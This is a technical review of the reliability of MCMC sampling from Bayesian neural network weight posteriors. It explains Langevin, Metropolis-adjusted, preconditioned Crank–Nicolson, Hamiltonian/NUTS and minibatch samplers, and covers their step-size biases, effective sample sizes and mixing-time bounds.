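# Reliability of MCMC sampling from the weight posteriors of deep neural networks

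## The weight posterior and what a trustworthy average from it requires

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training would normally fix. The modeller chooses a prior distribution before looking at any data. Combining this prior with the training data gives the posterior, which puts most of its probability on weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. Predictions, error rates and measures of uncertainty are averages over the posterior.

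Nobody can calculate these averages exactly for deep networks. The standard numerical tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that move randomly through the possible weights and, in the long run, spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still describes MCMC as the gold standard for samples that become exact in the limit, but one whose computation typically grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Real runs stop long before the limit, and researchers disagree about when a finite run on a deep network gives trustworthy averages.

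### The network and its posterior

In a fully connected network every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, write the input to unit $i$ of hidden layer $\ell$ as

$$h_i^{(\ell)}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}^{(\ell)}\, \sigma\big(h_j^{(\ell-1)}(x)\big),$$

where $N$ is the width (the number of units per hidden layer), the $W$ are weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. The first hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the raw input $x$ instead. After $L$ hidden layers, where $L$ is the depth, a last weighted sum gives the output $f_\theta(x)$, with $\theta$ standing for all the weights together. The prior makes each weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$,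 much like the random values from which ordinary training starts.

The loss measures how badly a given set of weights fits the $P$ training examples:

$$E(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \big(y_\mu - f_\theta(x_\mu)\big)^2 .$$

Multiplying the prior density $p_0(\theta)$ by a penalty for misfit gives the posterior,

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_0(\theta)\; e^{-E(\theta)/T}.$$

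This is Bayes' rule for labels that carry Gaussian noise of variance $T$. Physicists call $T$ the temperature, and it sets how strictly the samples must fit the data. One extra unit of loss divides the penalty factor by about 22,000 at $T = 0.1$ and by more than $10^{43}$ at $T = 0.01$. Another convention raises the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power $1/T$, so temperatures from different papers are not always comparable. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is an integral of unknown value over every possible set of weights, but MCMC algorithms use only ratios of the density or gradients of its logarithm, and $Z$ drops out of both.

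Baglioni and colleagues organise their results by the load, $\alpha = P/N$, the number of training examples per unit of width. A load above 1 does not mean that there are more training examples than weights. With $N = 200$, $L = 5$ and $P = 500$, the load is 2.5, but the connections between hidden layers alone hold $4 \times 200^2 = 160{,}000$ weights, or 320 for each training example. Five hundred labels cannot determine that many weights, so the posterior spreads over a large and complicated set of them. If the layers widen without limit while the data stay fixed, the load goes to zero. In this infinite-width limit the network becomes a Gaussian process, a much simpler model whose averages have exact formulas, at least for the squared loss used here. A substantial load is one sign that those formulas may no longer be accurate enough, and sampling is then the way to check.

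### What gets averaged

An observable is any quantity $B(\theta)$ that one can compute from a sampled network and average over the posterior. It may be a single weight, the output on one test image, or the error over a whole test set. The definition matters in detail. Baglioni and colleagues compute the squared test error of each sampled network and then average, which gives

$$\langle (y - f_\theta(x))^2 \rangle = \big(y - \langle f_\theta(x) \rangle\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f_\theta(x)],$$

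with angle brackets for posterior averages. Someone who averaged the networks' outputs first and scored the result would get only the first term on the right. That second procedure is close to the Bayesian model average that Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, study for classifiers, where the predicted probability of each class is its average over the posterior.

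Standard numerical integration is infeasible with this many weights. A grid with only two points per weight would have $2^{160{,}000}$ points in the example above. Drawing samples from a simpler distribution and reweighting them also fails. Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues (2024) show in *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* that the reweighting factors have variance $(1-\epsilon^2)^{-d/2} - 1$ in $d$ dimensions when the target has independent Gaussian components whose variance differs from the simpler distribution's by a fraction $\epsilon$. For a mismatch of 10 percent and 160,000 weights, this variance is about $10^{349}$, so a few samples would dominate the average.

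Sampling has the advantage that its error depends on how much the observable varies and on the number of independent samples, but not directly on the number of weights. Baglioni and colleagues call sampling from a deep posterior "a formidable task". They think it can be feasible only because they want low-dimensional summaries, such as the test error or at most the distribution of each output, rather than the full joint distribution of the weights.

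### Why a chain's average approaches the posterior average

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Here a state is a complete set of weights, and each algorithm has its own rule for changing them at each step. A distribution is stationary for the chain if, whenever the current state follows it, the next state does too. The designer of an MCMC algorithm chooses a rule whose stationary distribution is the posterior, or very close to it.

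Fearnhead and colleagues show the mechanism with a toy example, a walker on the corners of a polygon. At each step the walker moves one corner clockwise, moves one corner anticlockwise or stays put, each with probability 1/3, and the stationary distribution gives all corners equal probability. If the polygon has nine corners, the walker can get from any corner to any other in four steps with probability at least $(1/3)^4 = 1/81$. So after four steps at least a ninth of the walker's distribution is uniform, wherever the walk began. Each further round of four steps makes at least a ninth of the remainder uniform, so after $k$ rounds the part that still depends on the start is at most $(8/9)^k$, which is below 1 percent after 40 rounds.

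The ergodic theorem extends this to general chains. If the chain can reach every region and does not move in a fixed cycle, its distribution converges to the stationary one, and the average along a single run converges to the average over that distribution:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} B(\theta_t) \;\longrightarrow\; \langle B \rangle .$$

If the walker starts on one of two separate polygons with no path between them, its running average still settles, but only to the average over that polygon. A network with a Gaussian prior has no such gaps, since every set of weights has some posterior density, but regions of very low density can have nearly the same effect. Baglioni and colleagues list as a known hazard that chains can stay in one branch of the loss landscape for an exponentially long time. The theorem still holds for such a chain, but the run would have to be impractically long for the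 average to be reliable.

Even without barriers, the beginning of a run is unrepresentative. A chain usually starts from random weights that fit the data badly, and at first the pull towards lower loss dominates the random noise. Equilibration (also called thermalization or convergence) is the point from which the samples follow the stationary distribution and no longer depend on the start; in practice it is always approximate. Practitioners discard the samples before this point, which are called the burn-in or warmup. For the polygon, simple arithmetic gives a sufficient burn-in in advance. Margossian and Gelman (2023) point out in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* that for real problems one usually does not know beforehand how a sampler will behave on a given target. Their default is to use about half of each chain as warmup and then check for problems, for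 instance with R-hat, a statistic that compares several chains.

### How many samples a chain is worth

Successive states of a chain resemble each other, so 10,000 of them hold less information than 10,000 independent draws. Let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between the values of an observable $k$ samples apart, once the chain has equilibrated. For a long run of $n$ samples the variance of the average is approximately

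$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho_k\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n/(2\tau)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the observable's standard deviation over the posterior and the equation defines the autocorrelation time $\tau$. The 2 is there because each sample has correlated neighbours on both sides. If correlations shrink by a factor $e$ every 50 samples, the bracket comes to 100 and $\tau$ is 50. The quantity $n/(2\tau)$ is the effective sample size (ESS), the number of independent samples that would give the same statistical error.

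Suppose a run stores 10,000 networks after burn-in, and the test error has an autocorrelation time of 50 stored samples. The effective sample size is $10{,}000/(2 \times 50) = 100$, and the statistical error of the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{100}$, a tenth of the test error's standard deviation. Halving this statistical error takes four times as many networks.

Papers differ in how they define the autocorrelation time and in the unit they use for it. Fearnhead and colleagues include the factor 2 in the definition, so they would give the same chain a value of 100. The unit can be stored samples or updates of the weights. In a five-layer run that Baglioni and colleagues present as well behaved, 500 stored samples correspond to 500,000 updates, so the autocorrelation time would be a thousand times larger in updates than in stored samples.

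Each observable has its own effective sample size, so no single value describes the whole chain. A run may yield thousands of effective samples of the test error but only a few of a particular weight. For Bayesian neural networks, Margossian and Gelman advise looking at the predictions, since the individual weights are not of interest.

The number of effective samples needed depends on the purpose. Margossian and Gelman fitted an epidemic model to an influenza outbreak at a British boarding school and estimated the typical recovery time. Five repeats with 4,000 draws each all gave a median of 1.85 days, while five with 40 draws each, worth about 20 independent ones, gave medians between 1.79 and 1.86. The less precise estimate is just as useful to a doctor, because the model's uncertainty about the recovery time runs from about 1.6 to 2.1 days. Margossian and Gelman still recommend a measured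 effective sample size of at least 100, mainly because estimates of error are unreliable below that. They see good reason to use far more computation in statistical physics, where the average itself is the goal.

### Three ways for the average to be wrong

*The chain has not equilibrated.* Its samples still reflect its starting point or a region it has not yet left. Running the chain longer eventually fixes this, but more samples from the same region only make a wrong estimate look more precise.

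*The chain has equilibrated but holds too few independent samples.* The result is ordinary statistical error, which shrinks as one over the square root of the effective sample size. It can be estimated from the chain's own fluctuations, for example with the blocking method, which averages over increasingly long blocks of the run.

*The algorithm's stationary distribution differs slightly from the target.* Some samplers approximate a continuous process with finite steps and do not correct the resulting error. Take a single weight whose target is a Gaussian of variance 1, and update it by $\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\theta + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The stationary variance $v$ must satisfy $v = (1-\eta)^2 v + 2\eta$, which gives $v = 1/(1 - \eta/2)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the stationary variance is about 5 percent too large, however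 long the sampler runs. Reducing this error requires a smaller step or a correction to the algorithm. Baglioni and colleagues used steps of about 0.001 and reran with a smaller step to confirm that the averages agreed within statistical error.

Margossian and Gelman split the expected squared error of a chain's average into its squared bias plus its variance. Having too few independent samples increases the variance. Incomplete equilibration and a faulty stationary distribution both cause bias, which is harder to detect from a single run. The effective sample size does not measure this bias, because its formula assumes the chain is already in equilibrium. A chain can therefore have an effective sample size of 100 while sampling the wrong region.

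Remedies also have to share the same computing time. A longer burn-in leaves fewer samples to average, and *Explicit error bounds for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2011) optimises this trade-off for a fixed total number of steps. A smaller step size reduces the algorithm's bias but makes successive states more alike and slows equilibration.

### What people want the averages for

One practical reason to use the weight posterior is to identify predictions that deserve less confidence. If networks from the posterior give different predictions for the same input, we should be less confident in the prediction there. Izmailov and colleagues cite uses of Bayesian methods from astrophysics to the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease.

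Such applications nearly always rely on approximations that need less computation, so MCMC is also useful as a standard for judging them. To build such a standard, Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but computationally demanding sampler, on 512 of Google's specialised chips. A single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they did not propose this as a practical method. To their knowledge, nobody had directly tested how well the popular approximations match the true posterior on realistic networks and datasets.

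Baglioni and colleagues derive approximate formulas for the training and test error of finite deep networks and compare them with sampled values. In one set of experiments on artificial data, the largest gaps between the predicted and sampled test error were 5 to 8 percent. A gap of that size is informative only if the sampling error is clearly smaller.

The requirements above are for a faithful average, meaning one close to what the exact posterior would give. A faithful average does not always predict better than an unfaithful one. Predictions are commonly scored by *test log-likelihood*, the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to held-out data, where higher is better. In a regression example from *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (2019), an approximation that needs little computation scored −0.25, although its uncertainty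 was far too small, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, standing in for the true posterior, scored −0.42. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) gives further cases in which the higher-scoring approximation is the worse match to the posterior. This can happen because the exact posterior depends on a chosen prior and noise level, and a poor choice can make it predict worse than a distorted version.

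Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, concludes that we should judge an approximate posterior by how useful it is on well-chosen tasks rather than by how close it is to the exact posterior. That is reasonable for someone who needs predictions, but it does not help with a test like Baglioni and colleagues', where the theory concerns the posterior average itself. If a chain gave a lower test error because it had settled in the wrong region of weight space, the result would count as evidence against formulas that may be right.

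## The main sampling algorithms and the errors each makes

Baglioni and colleagues sampled their deep networks with four algorithms: Langevin Monte Carlo (LMC), its Metropolis-adjusted form (MALA), preconditioned Crank–Nicolson (pCN) and the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). All four move every weight at once, but they choose the move differently and produce different errors in the averages. For large datasets, most people use other samplers that compute gradients on small batches of the data, which adds a further bias.

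### Langevin Monte Carlo

LMC is gradient descent with added noise. One update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla E_{\text{reg}}(\theta_t) + \sqrt{2T\eta}\;\xi_t, \qquad E_{\text{reg}}(\theta) = E(\theta) + \frac{T\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise for every weight. $E_{\text{reg}}$ is the loss plus a penalty that comes from the Gaussian prior, so the posterior density is proportional to $e^{-E_{\text{reg}}/T}$. Without the noise, the weights would settle in a minimum. The factor $\sqrt{2T\eta}$ gives the noise just the strength at which the stationary distribution approaches the posterior as the steps become very small.

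With finite steps there is a bias proportional to $\eta$, as in the earlier example of a single Gaussian weight. Along a direction in which $E_{\text{reg}}$ is a parabola with curvature $k$, the posterior variance is $T/k$, but LMC produces

$$v = \frac{T}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\eta k/2}.$$

The relative error in the variance is about $\eta k/2$, so it is largest where the loss curves most sharply. At $\eta = 0.001$ the variance is 5 percent too large for a curvature of 100, and LMC diverges for curvatures above 2,000. In directions that the data do not constrain, the chain instead moves slowly. The only curvature there is the prior's, $T\lambda$, so the chain needs about $1/(\eta T\lambda)$ steps to reach a nearly independent value. This is 200,000 steps at the same $\eta$ with $T = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, the values Baglioni and colleagues used in their most difficult ReLU experiments.

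Baglioni and colleagues mostly used LMC, with a step size of 0.001 and chains of about 10 million steps. By the arithmetic above, such a chain gives only about 25 effective samples of an unconstrained direction at the lower temperature. That may not matter for the test error, which can depend very little on such directions.

Baglioni and colleagues checked for step-size bias by halving the step to 0.0005. Their published example uses networks with two hidden layers and the smooth activation function Erf, 250 training photographs from CIFAR-10, and a temperature of 0.01. The training and test errors for the two step sizes agreed at every width they tried. Because the bias is proportional to the step size, the difference between the two runs is only half the bias at the larger step, so agreement to within 1 percent would still allow a bias of 2 percent at that step. The example is also weak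 evidence about deep ReLU networks, which are harder to sample. For those, they used samplers without step-size bias.

### Detailed balance and the accept/reject test

A chain satisfies detailed balance if, for every pair of states,

$$p(\theta)\,K(\theta\to\theta') = p(\theta')\,K(\theta'\to\theta),$$

where $p$ is the posterior density and $K$ is the probability density of moving from one state to the other in one update. Imagine a very large number of chains whose states follow the posterior. Detailed balance means that in every update as many chains move from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ as from $\theta'$ to $\theta$. The overall distribution then stays the same, so the posterior is stationary.

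The Metropolis–Hastings test achieves this for almost any rule that proposes moves. If the rule proposes $\theta'$ from $\theta$ with probability density $q(\theta\to\theta')$, the algorithm accepts the proposal with probability

$$a = \min\left(1,\; \frac{p(\theta')\,q(\theta'\to\theta)}{p(\theta)\,q(\theta\to\theta')}\right).$$

After a rejection the chain stays where it is and counts its current state again.

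Suppose state A is four times as probable as state B, and each is equally likely to be proposed from the other. The Metropolis-Hastings test accepts every proposed move from B to A but only a quarter of those from A to B. Since four times as many chains are at A, equal numbers move in each direction on average. The same argument works for asymmetric proposals because the acceptance ratio includes both proposal densities.

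MALA uses an LMC step as its proposal and then applies this test. The proposal density is

$$q(\theta\to\theta') \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\theta'-\theta+\eta\nabla E_{\text{reg}}(\theta)\rVert^2}{4\eta T}\right).$$

The gradient at $\theta'$ usually differs from the gradient at $\theta$, so the forward and reverse proposal densities differ too, and omitting them from the acceptance test would give the wrong stationary distribution. Including them removes MALA's step-size bias, but each update takes more computation and some moves are rejected. With the step size fixed at 0.001, Baglioni and colleagues found that MALA accepted about 80 percent of proposals with five hidden layers and about 40 percent with ten. At a fixed step size, the acceptance rate also falls towards zero as the layers widen, which is one reason network size affects how much computation sampling takes.

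Those runs used the same step size as LMC, so one might read the low acceptance rate at ten layers as a sign that LMC is badly biased there. But the test combines the errors from all the weights, and their sum can be large while the effect on any one observable is small. Izmailov and colleagues give an example from HMC on a 20-layer image classifier. They switched off the accept/reject test, ran 50 iterations at each of four step sizes, and recorded the acceptance probabilities the test would have used:

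| Step size | Mean acceptance probability | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 72.2% | −0.331 |
| 0.00005 | 46.3% | −0.3406 |
| 0.0001 | 22.2% | −0.3407 |
| 0.0005 | 12.5% | −0.895 |

The acceptance probability halves between the second and third rows, but the predictions score almost the same. At the largest step size, the predictions score much worse, although acceptance falls by only another ten percentage points. A low acceptance rate is therefore a reason to check an uncorrected sampler, but it is a poor measure of the bias in the sampler's averages.

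### Preconditioned Crank–Nicolson

pCN uses no gradients. It shrinks all the weights slightly, adds noise drawn from the prior, and tests only the change in the loss:

$$\theta' = \sqrt{1-\phi^2}\;\theta + \frac{\phi}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\,\xi, \qquad a = \min\left(1,\; e^{-[E(\theta')-E(\theta)]/T}\right).$$

The number $\phi$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the move. If a weight has the prior variance $1/\lambda$ before the proposal, it has the same variance afterwards, because $(1-\phi^2)/\lambda + \phi^2/\lambda = 1/\lambda$. The proposal satisfies detailed balance for the prior, so the prior cancels from the acceptance test and only the likelihood remains. Without data, pCN would accept every proposal, however many weights the network had.

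Once a network fits the data well, a large random change to its weights almost always raises the loss. At $T = 0.01$, a proposal that raises the loss by 0.05 is accepted with probability $e^{-5}$, or 0.7 percent. Baglioni and colleagues therefore kept the changes small by setting $\phi = 0.002$, and pCN accepted about 48 percent of proposals with five hidden layers and 27 percent with ten.

Each such move shrinks the old weights by only two parts in a million, so the correlation with the starting weights takes roughly 500,000 accepted moves to fall by a factor of $e$, or one to two million updates at these acceptance rates. pCN has the right stationary distribution, but a run of several million updates may contain only a few independent sets of weights.

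### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the No-U-Turn Sampler

LMC, MALA and pCN all add fresh noise at each small step, so over flat parts of the posterior they move like a random walk, and going ten times as far takes about a hundred times as many steps. HMC avoids much of this by moving in one direction for longer. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape of height $U(\theta) = E_{\text{reg}}(\theta)/T$. Each iteration draws a random momentum $r$ from a standard Gaussian and then follows the particle's motion with the leapfrog method, which repeats three operations:

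$$r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \Delta\, r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(\theta).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the step size. Exact motion would conserve the total energy $H = U(\theta) + \lVert r\rVert^2/2$, but leapfrog conserves it only approximately. HMC corrects for the difference by accepting the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}}-H_{\text{end}}})$. This probability requires no other correction terms because leapfrog preserves volume and retraces its path if one reverses the momentum. If the energy error is small, HMC can accept a point far from the start.

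To make HMC trajectories long enough, Izmailov and colleagues recommend simulating each one for a time of $\pi\sigma/2$, where $\sigma$ is the prior's standard deviation. On a spherical Gaussian with that standard deviation, the particle oscillates, and this time is a quarter of its period. Its final position then depends only on its random initial momentum, so the new sample is independent of the old one. A network posterior is not a spherical Gaussian, but they argue that in large networks the prior mostly determines the posterior's scale. In their tests, longer trajectories improved accuracy and log-likelihood. With $\sigma = 0.45$ and a step size of $\Delta = 0.00001$, each trajectory takes about 70,000 gradient evaluations. Earlier HMC studies of neural networks had generally used no more than 100 per trajectory.

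Leapfrog is less accurate on ReLU networks because the slope of ReLU jumps at zero, which puts kinks in the landscape. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (2024) shows that the error of a leapfrog step then no longer shrinks as $\Delta^3$, as it does on smooth landscapes, so a ReLU network needs smaller steps for the same acceptance rate. Izmailov and colleagues found that acceptance improved when they replaced ReLU with Swish, a smooth alternative. The kinks make HMC less efficient, but the accept/reject test still keeps the stationary distribution correct.

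NUTS chooses the trajectory length automatically. It extends the path forwards and backwards in simulated time until the path starts to turn back on itself, then picks the next state from the points along it by a rule that leaves the posterior stationary. Baglioni and colleagues used NumPyro's implementation with 500 warm-up steps. The loss reached its typical level within about ten steps, and the rest were for tuning. The resulting step sizes were between 0.0001 and 0.001, the trajectory lengths were of order 1,000, and the acceptance rates were between 0.7 and 0.95. One NUTS sample therefore takes far more computation than one LMC update, but it also moves much further.

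NUTS samples are exact and free from systematic error, as Baglioni and colleagues describe them, only if the chain has reached its stationary distribution. The accept/reject test does not guarantee that it has. The tuning also depends on where the chain was during warm-up, so the same step size may work less well elsewhere.

### Gradients from minibatches

The algorithms so far compute each gradient as a sum over the full training set. This is practical for 500 examples but slow for 60,000, especially if each sample requires thousands of gradients. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) instead makes each LMC update with the gradient from a small random batch of examples, scaled up to estimate the gradient over the full set. The estimate is right on average but varies from batch to batch.

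The parabola from the LMC example shows the effect. If the choice of batch adds noise of variance $s^2$ to the gradient, the stationary variance becomes

$$v = \frac{T + \eta s^2/2}{k\,(1-\eta k/2)}.$$

Batch noise with variance $s^2$ acts like an increase in temperature of $\eta s^2/2$. At $T = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.001$, a variance of 20 doubles the temperature. In a real network the noise differs between directions and between regions of weight space, so lowering $T$ by a fixed amount cannot cancel it. An accept/reject test could cancel it, but the standard test needs the loss on the full dataset, which would use up much of the computation saved by using batches.

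Izmailov and colleagues regard stochastic-gradient samplers as biased because they skip the accept/reject test and because batch noise distorts their stationary distribution. In their comparison, the predictions of standard SGLD were about as close to those of full HMC as a deep ensemble's were. This is a weak result for SGLD, since a deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks that makes no attempt to sample the posterior.

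Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, reduce the bias by changing the order of the batches. They use kinetic Langevin dynamics, which gives the weights a momentum, as in HMC, but applies friction and noise throughout the motion:

$$d\theta = r\,dt, \qquad dr = -\nabla U(\theta)\,dt - \gamma r\,dt + \sqrt{2\gamma}\,dW,$$

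where $\gamma$ is the friction and $dW$ is random noise. Momentum can speed up convergence compared with plain Langevin dynamics. A further variant adds noise directly to the position as well, but Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Analysis for Hessian-free High-resolution Monte Carlo Sampling*, find that at high accuracy their best bound on its cost has the same leading order as for the ordinary kinetic version.

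With full gradients, the better discretizations of kinetic Langevin dynamics have a bias proportional to the square of the step size $h$. Drawing minibatches independently makes the bias proportional to $h$, so halving the step size removes half of it instead of three quarters. Paulin and colleagues divide the data at random into batches, use each batch once, and then use them again in reverse order. This double sweep is symmetric in time, which cancels the leading error, and each step still needs only one batch.

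They tested this on a one-dimensional Gaussian with two batches, where they could measure the bias accurately. The double sweep restored the $h^2$ behaviour. Drawing the batches without replacement and omitting the reverse sweep did about as well, although they have no proof for that case. Their main theorem for the double sweep assumes a posterior with a single, sufficiently curved peak. They mention an extension to posteriors that are irregular only within a limited region, but neural network posteriors can have many modes and very sharp curvature.

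Paulin and colleagues therefore changed the target distribution for neural networks. They trained a convolutional image classifier, added a quadratic penalty that keeps the weights near the trained solution, and sampled from the resulting local distribution. Sampling took 40 passes through the data, twice as many as training. Repeating the procedure from several trained networks gave slightly better accuracy than plain ensembles of the same size and clearly better calibration, meaning its predicted probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies.

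These predictions are useful, but they are not averages over the full posterior. Paulin and colleagues acknowledge that the local distribution can be far from the full posterior. Pooling the same number of samples from each trained network also weights all regions equally, whereas the posterior weights them by their probability. The $h^2$ result limits the error from steps and batches within a region, but not the error from this equal weighting.

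*From Global to Local* (2025) argues that local sampling is a more sensible goal for neural networks than sampling the full posterior. Many changes to a network's weights leave the posterior density unchanged, and this degeneracy violates the usual conditions of convergence theorems for stochastic-gradient samplers. The paper also cites negative results suggesting that these samplers may not converge to the full posterior. Its proposed benchmark tests whether a sampler reproduces known facts about how volume scales near a given solution.

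Microcanonical Langevin samplers keep the particle's total energy fixed, whereas HMC gives it a new random energy at every iteration. The energy function is chosen so that the fraction of time the particle spends in each region still matches that region's posterior probability. Noise changes the particle's direction but not its energy. These samplers usually run without an accept/reject test, so some step-size bias remains.

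*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) applies the idea to Bayesian neural networks, starting each chain from a trained network. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) uses a version of this method as a baseline, running ten chains that each take 50,000 tuning steps and then 10,000 sampling steps, and keeping every tenth sample. Every step uses the full dataset, which is practical because the networks have only about 700 weights. The 2026 paper compares this baseline with minibatch samplers in two ways. The first gives every method the same number of steps, so the minibatch methods make fewer passes through the data. The second has the minibatch methods complete a full pass for each sample, which takes many more steps.

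### Step sizes that change during the run

Optimizers such as Adam adjust the step size for each weight according to its recent gradients. Some samplers do the same, since steep directions need small steps and flat directions need large ones. *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods* (Rensmeyer and Niggemann, 2024) examines several of these samplers, including some published with theorems stating that they work. It shows that they can have a substantial bias even with full-batch gradients and vanishingly small steps.

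A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let the step size be $\eta\, g(\theta)$, so that it depends on the current position:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g(\theta)\, U'(\theta) + \sqrt{2\eta\, g(\theta)}\;\xi.$$

As $\eta$ goes to zero, the stationary density approaches one proportional to $p(\theta)/g(\theta)$ instead of $p(\theta)$. If two regions have equal posterior probability and $g$ is twice as large in one of them, the chain spends half as much time there as in the other. A step-halving check like the one for LMC would miss this error, because at small $\eta$ both runs would sample from nearly the same wrong density.

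In this example, adding a drift term, $\eta\, g'(\theta)$, restores the correct distribution. Rensmeyer and Niggemann found a simple fix for most of the algorithms they studied, though it requires more computation. Standard NUTS avoids the problem by tuning its step size during warm-up and then keeping it fixed.

### Comparing samplers that move differently

For the deepest and most heavily loaded networks, Baglioni and colleagues compared LMC, MALA, pCN and NUTS on the same posterior. They chose these four samplers because the samplers do not all explore weight space in the same way. The resulting averages agreed.

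MALA takes the same steps as LMC but has no step-size bias, so agreement between the two limits how large that bias can be in deep ReLU networks, where the two-layer example is of little help. pCN uses no gradients, so comparing it with the other samplers would expose a mistake in the gradient code or a slowdown caused by gradients shrinking across many layers. NUTS moves longer distances and is less prone to the slow random walk of the other three.

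Comparing samplers cannot reveal an error common to all of them. They all evaluate the same loss and prior, so an error in either would affect every result. They also all move through weight space along more or less continuous paths. Suppose two regions are separated by a barrier where the loss is 0.2 higher. At $T = 0.01$, the likelihood factor at the top of the barrier is $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths, of its value at the bottom. Unless the passage is exceptionally wide, a sampler with the correct stationary distribution will almost never be at the top of the barrier, whether it moves by gradients, random proposals or momentum. Four samplers that start on the same side can therefore give very similar results while all missing the other region.

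Baglioni and colleagues saw something similar in ReLU networks with six or more hidden layers, where all four samplers stayed on a long plateau before the loss dropped. If the researchers had stopped every run on the plateau, the averages from the four samplers would have matched, even though those averages later changed.

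## The case that these posteriors cannot be sampled reliably

The deep ReLU chains that stayed on a plateau left it before the runs ended, but sceptics expect there to be regions that a chain would not leave, or would never find, in any feasible run. According to Baglioni and colleagues, researchers often thought that MCMC could not reliably sample the weight posteriors of deep networks, at least until Li and Sompolinsky's work on deep linear networks in 2021. The doubt arose partly because theory gives no useful guarantee for posteriors of this kind, and partly from a picture of the loss landscape that has since changed a good deal.

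### What mixing-time bounds guarantee

For the walker on the polygon, a short calculation gave a sufficient burn-in before the walk began. A mixing-time bound does the same for a sampler. Let $p_k$ be the distribution of the chain's state after $k$ steps and $p$ the target distribution. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, define the mixing time as

$$\tau(\epsilon) = \min\{k : \lVert p_k - p\rVert_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \epsilon\}.$$

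The total variation distance in this formula is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, no probability is off by more than one percentage point.

Good bounds exist for strongly log-concave targets. Write the target density as proportional to $e^{-U}$, so that $U = E_{\text{reg}}/T$ for a network. The target is strongly log-concave if $U$ has a curvature of at least some $m > 0$ in every direction at every point, which makes the landscape a single bowl. Now suppose that two LMC chains start in different places but receive the same random noise. The noise cancels from their difference:

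$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta'_{t+1} = (\theta_t-\theta'_t) - h\,\big[\nabla U(\theta_t)-\nabla U(\theta'_t)\big].$$

If no curvature exceeds $\Lambda$ and the step $h$ is at most $1/\Lambda$, each update multiplies the distance between the chains by at most $1 - hm$. With $h = 1/\Lambda$, the number of updates needed for the chains to nearly merge is a few times the condition number $\kappa = \Lambda/m$, wherever they started.

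If the posterior were strongly log-concave, with $E_{\text{reg}}$ shaped like a single bowl, the work needed to sample it would grow more slowly than the number of weights. *Minimax Mixing Time of the Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm for Log-Concave Sampling* (Wu, Schmidler and Chen, 2021) shows that MALA needs on the order of $\kappa\sqrt{d}$ steps in $d$ dimensions from a warm start, meaning a starting distribution that already overlaps well with the target. If the curvature of $E_{\text{reg}}$ ranges from 100 down to the prior's 0.005, as in the earlier LMC examples, $\kappa$ is 20,000, and with 160,000 weights $\kappa\sqrt{d}$ is 8 million. The fastest samplers listed in *Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities* (Zhou and Suzuki, 2026) need on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa}\,d^{1/4}$ gradient evaluations, or about 2,800. Both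 figures leave out constants and logarithms, but sampling such a posterior over 160,000 weights would clearly be manageable.

The bounds become much worse when the landscape is not bowl-shaped everywhere. Ma and colleagues let it be nonconvex inside a ball of radius $R$ and require strong convexity only outside. Their bound for LMC contains the factor $e^{32\Lambda R^2}$, which is about $8\times 10^{13}$ for $\Lambda R^2 = 1$ and about $10^{139}$ for $\Lambda R^2 = 10$. Lowering the temperature $T$ makes this factor larger, because dividing the loss by $T$ raises $\Lambda$. Momentum improves the dependence on dimension from $d$ to $\sqrt{d}$ in *Sharp convergence rates for Langevin dynamics in the nonconvex setting* (2018), but the bound is still exponential in $\Lambda R^2$.

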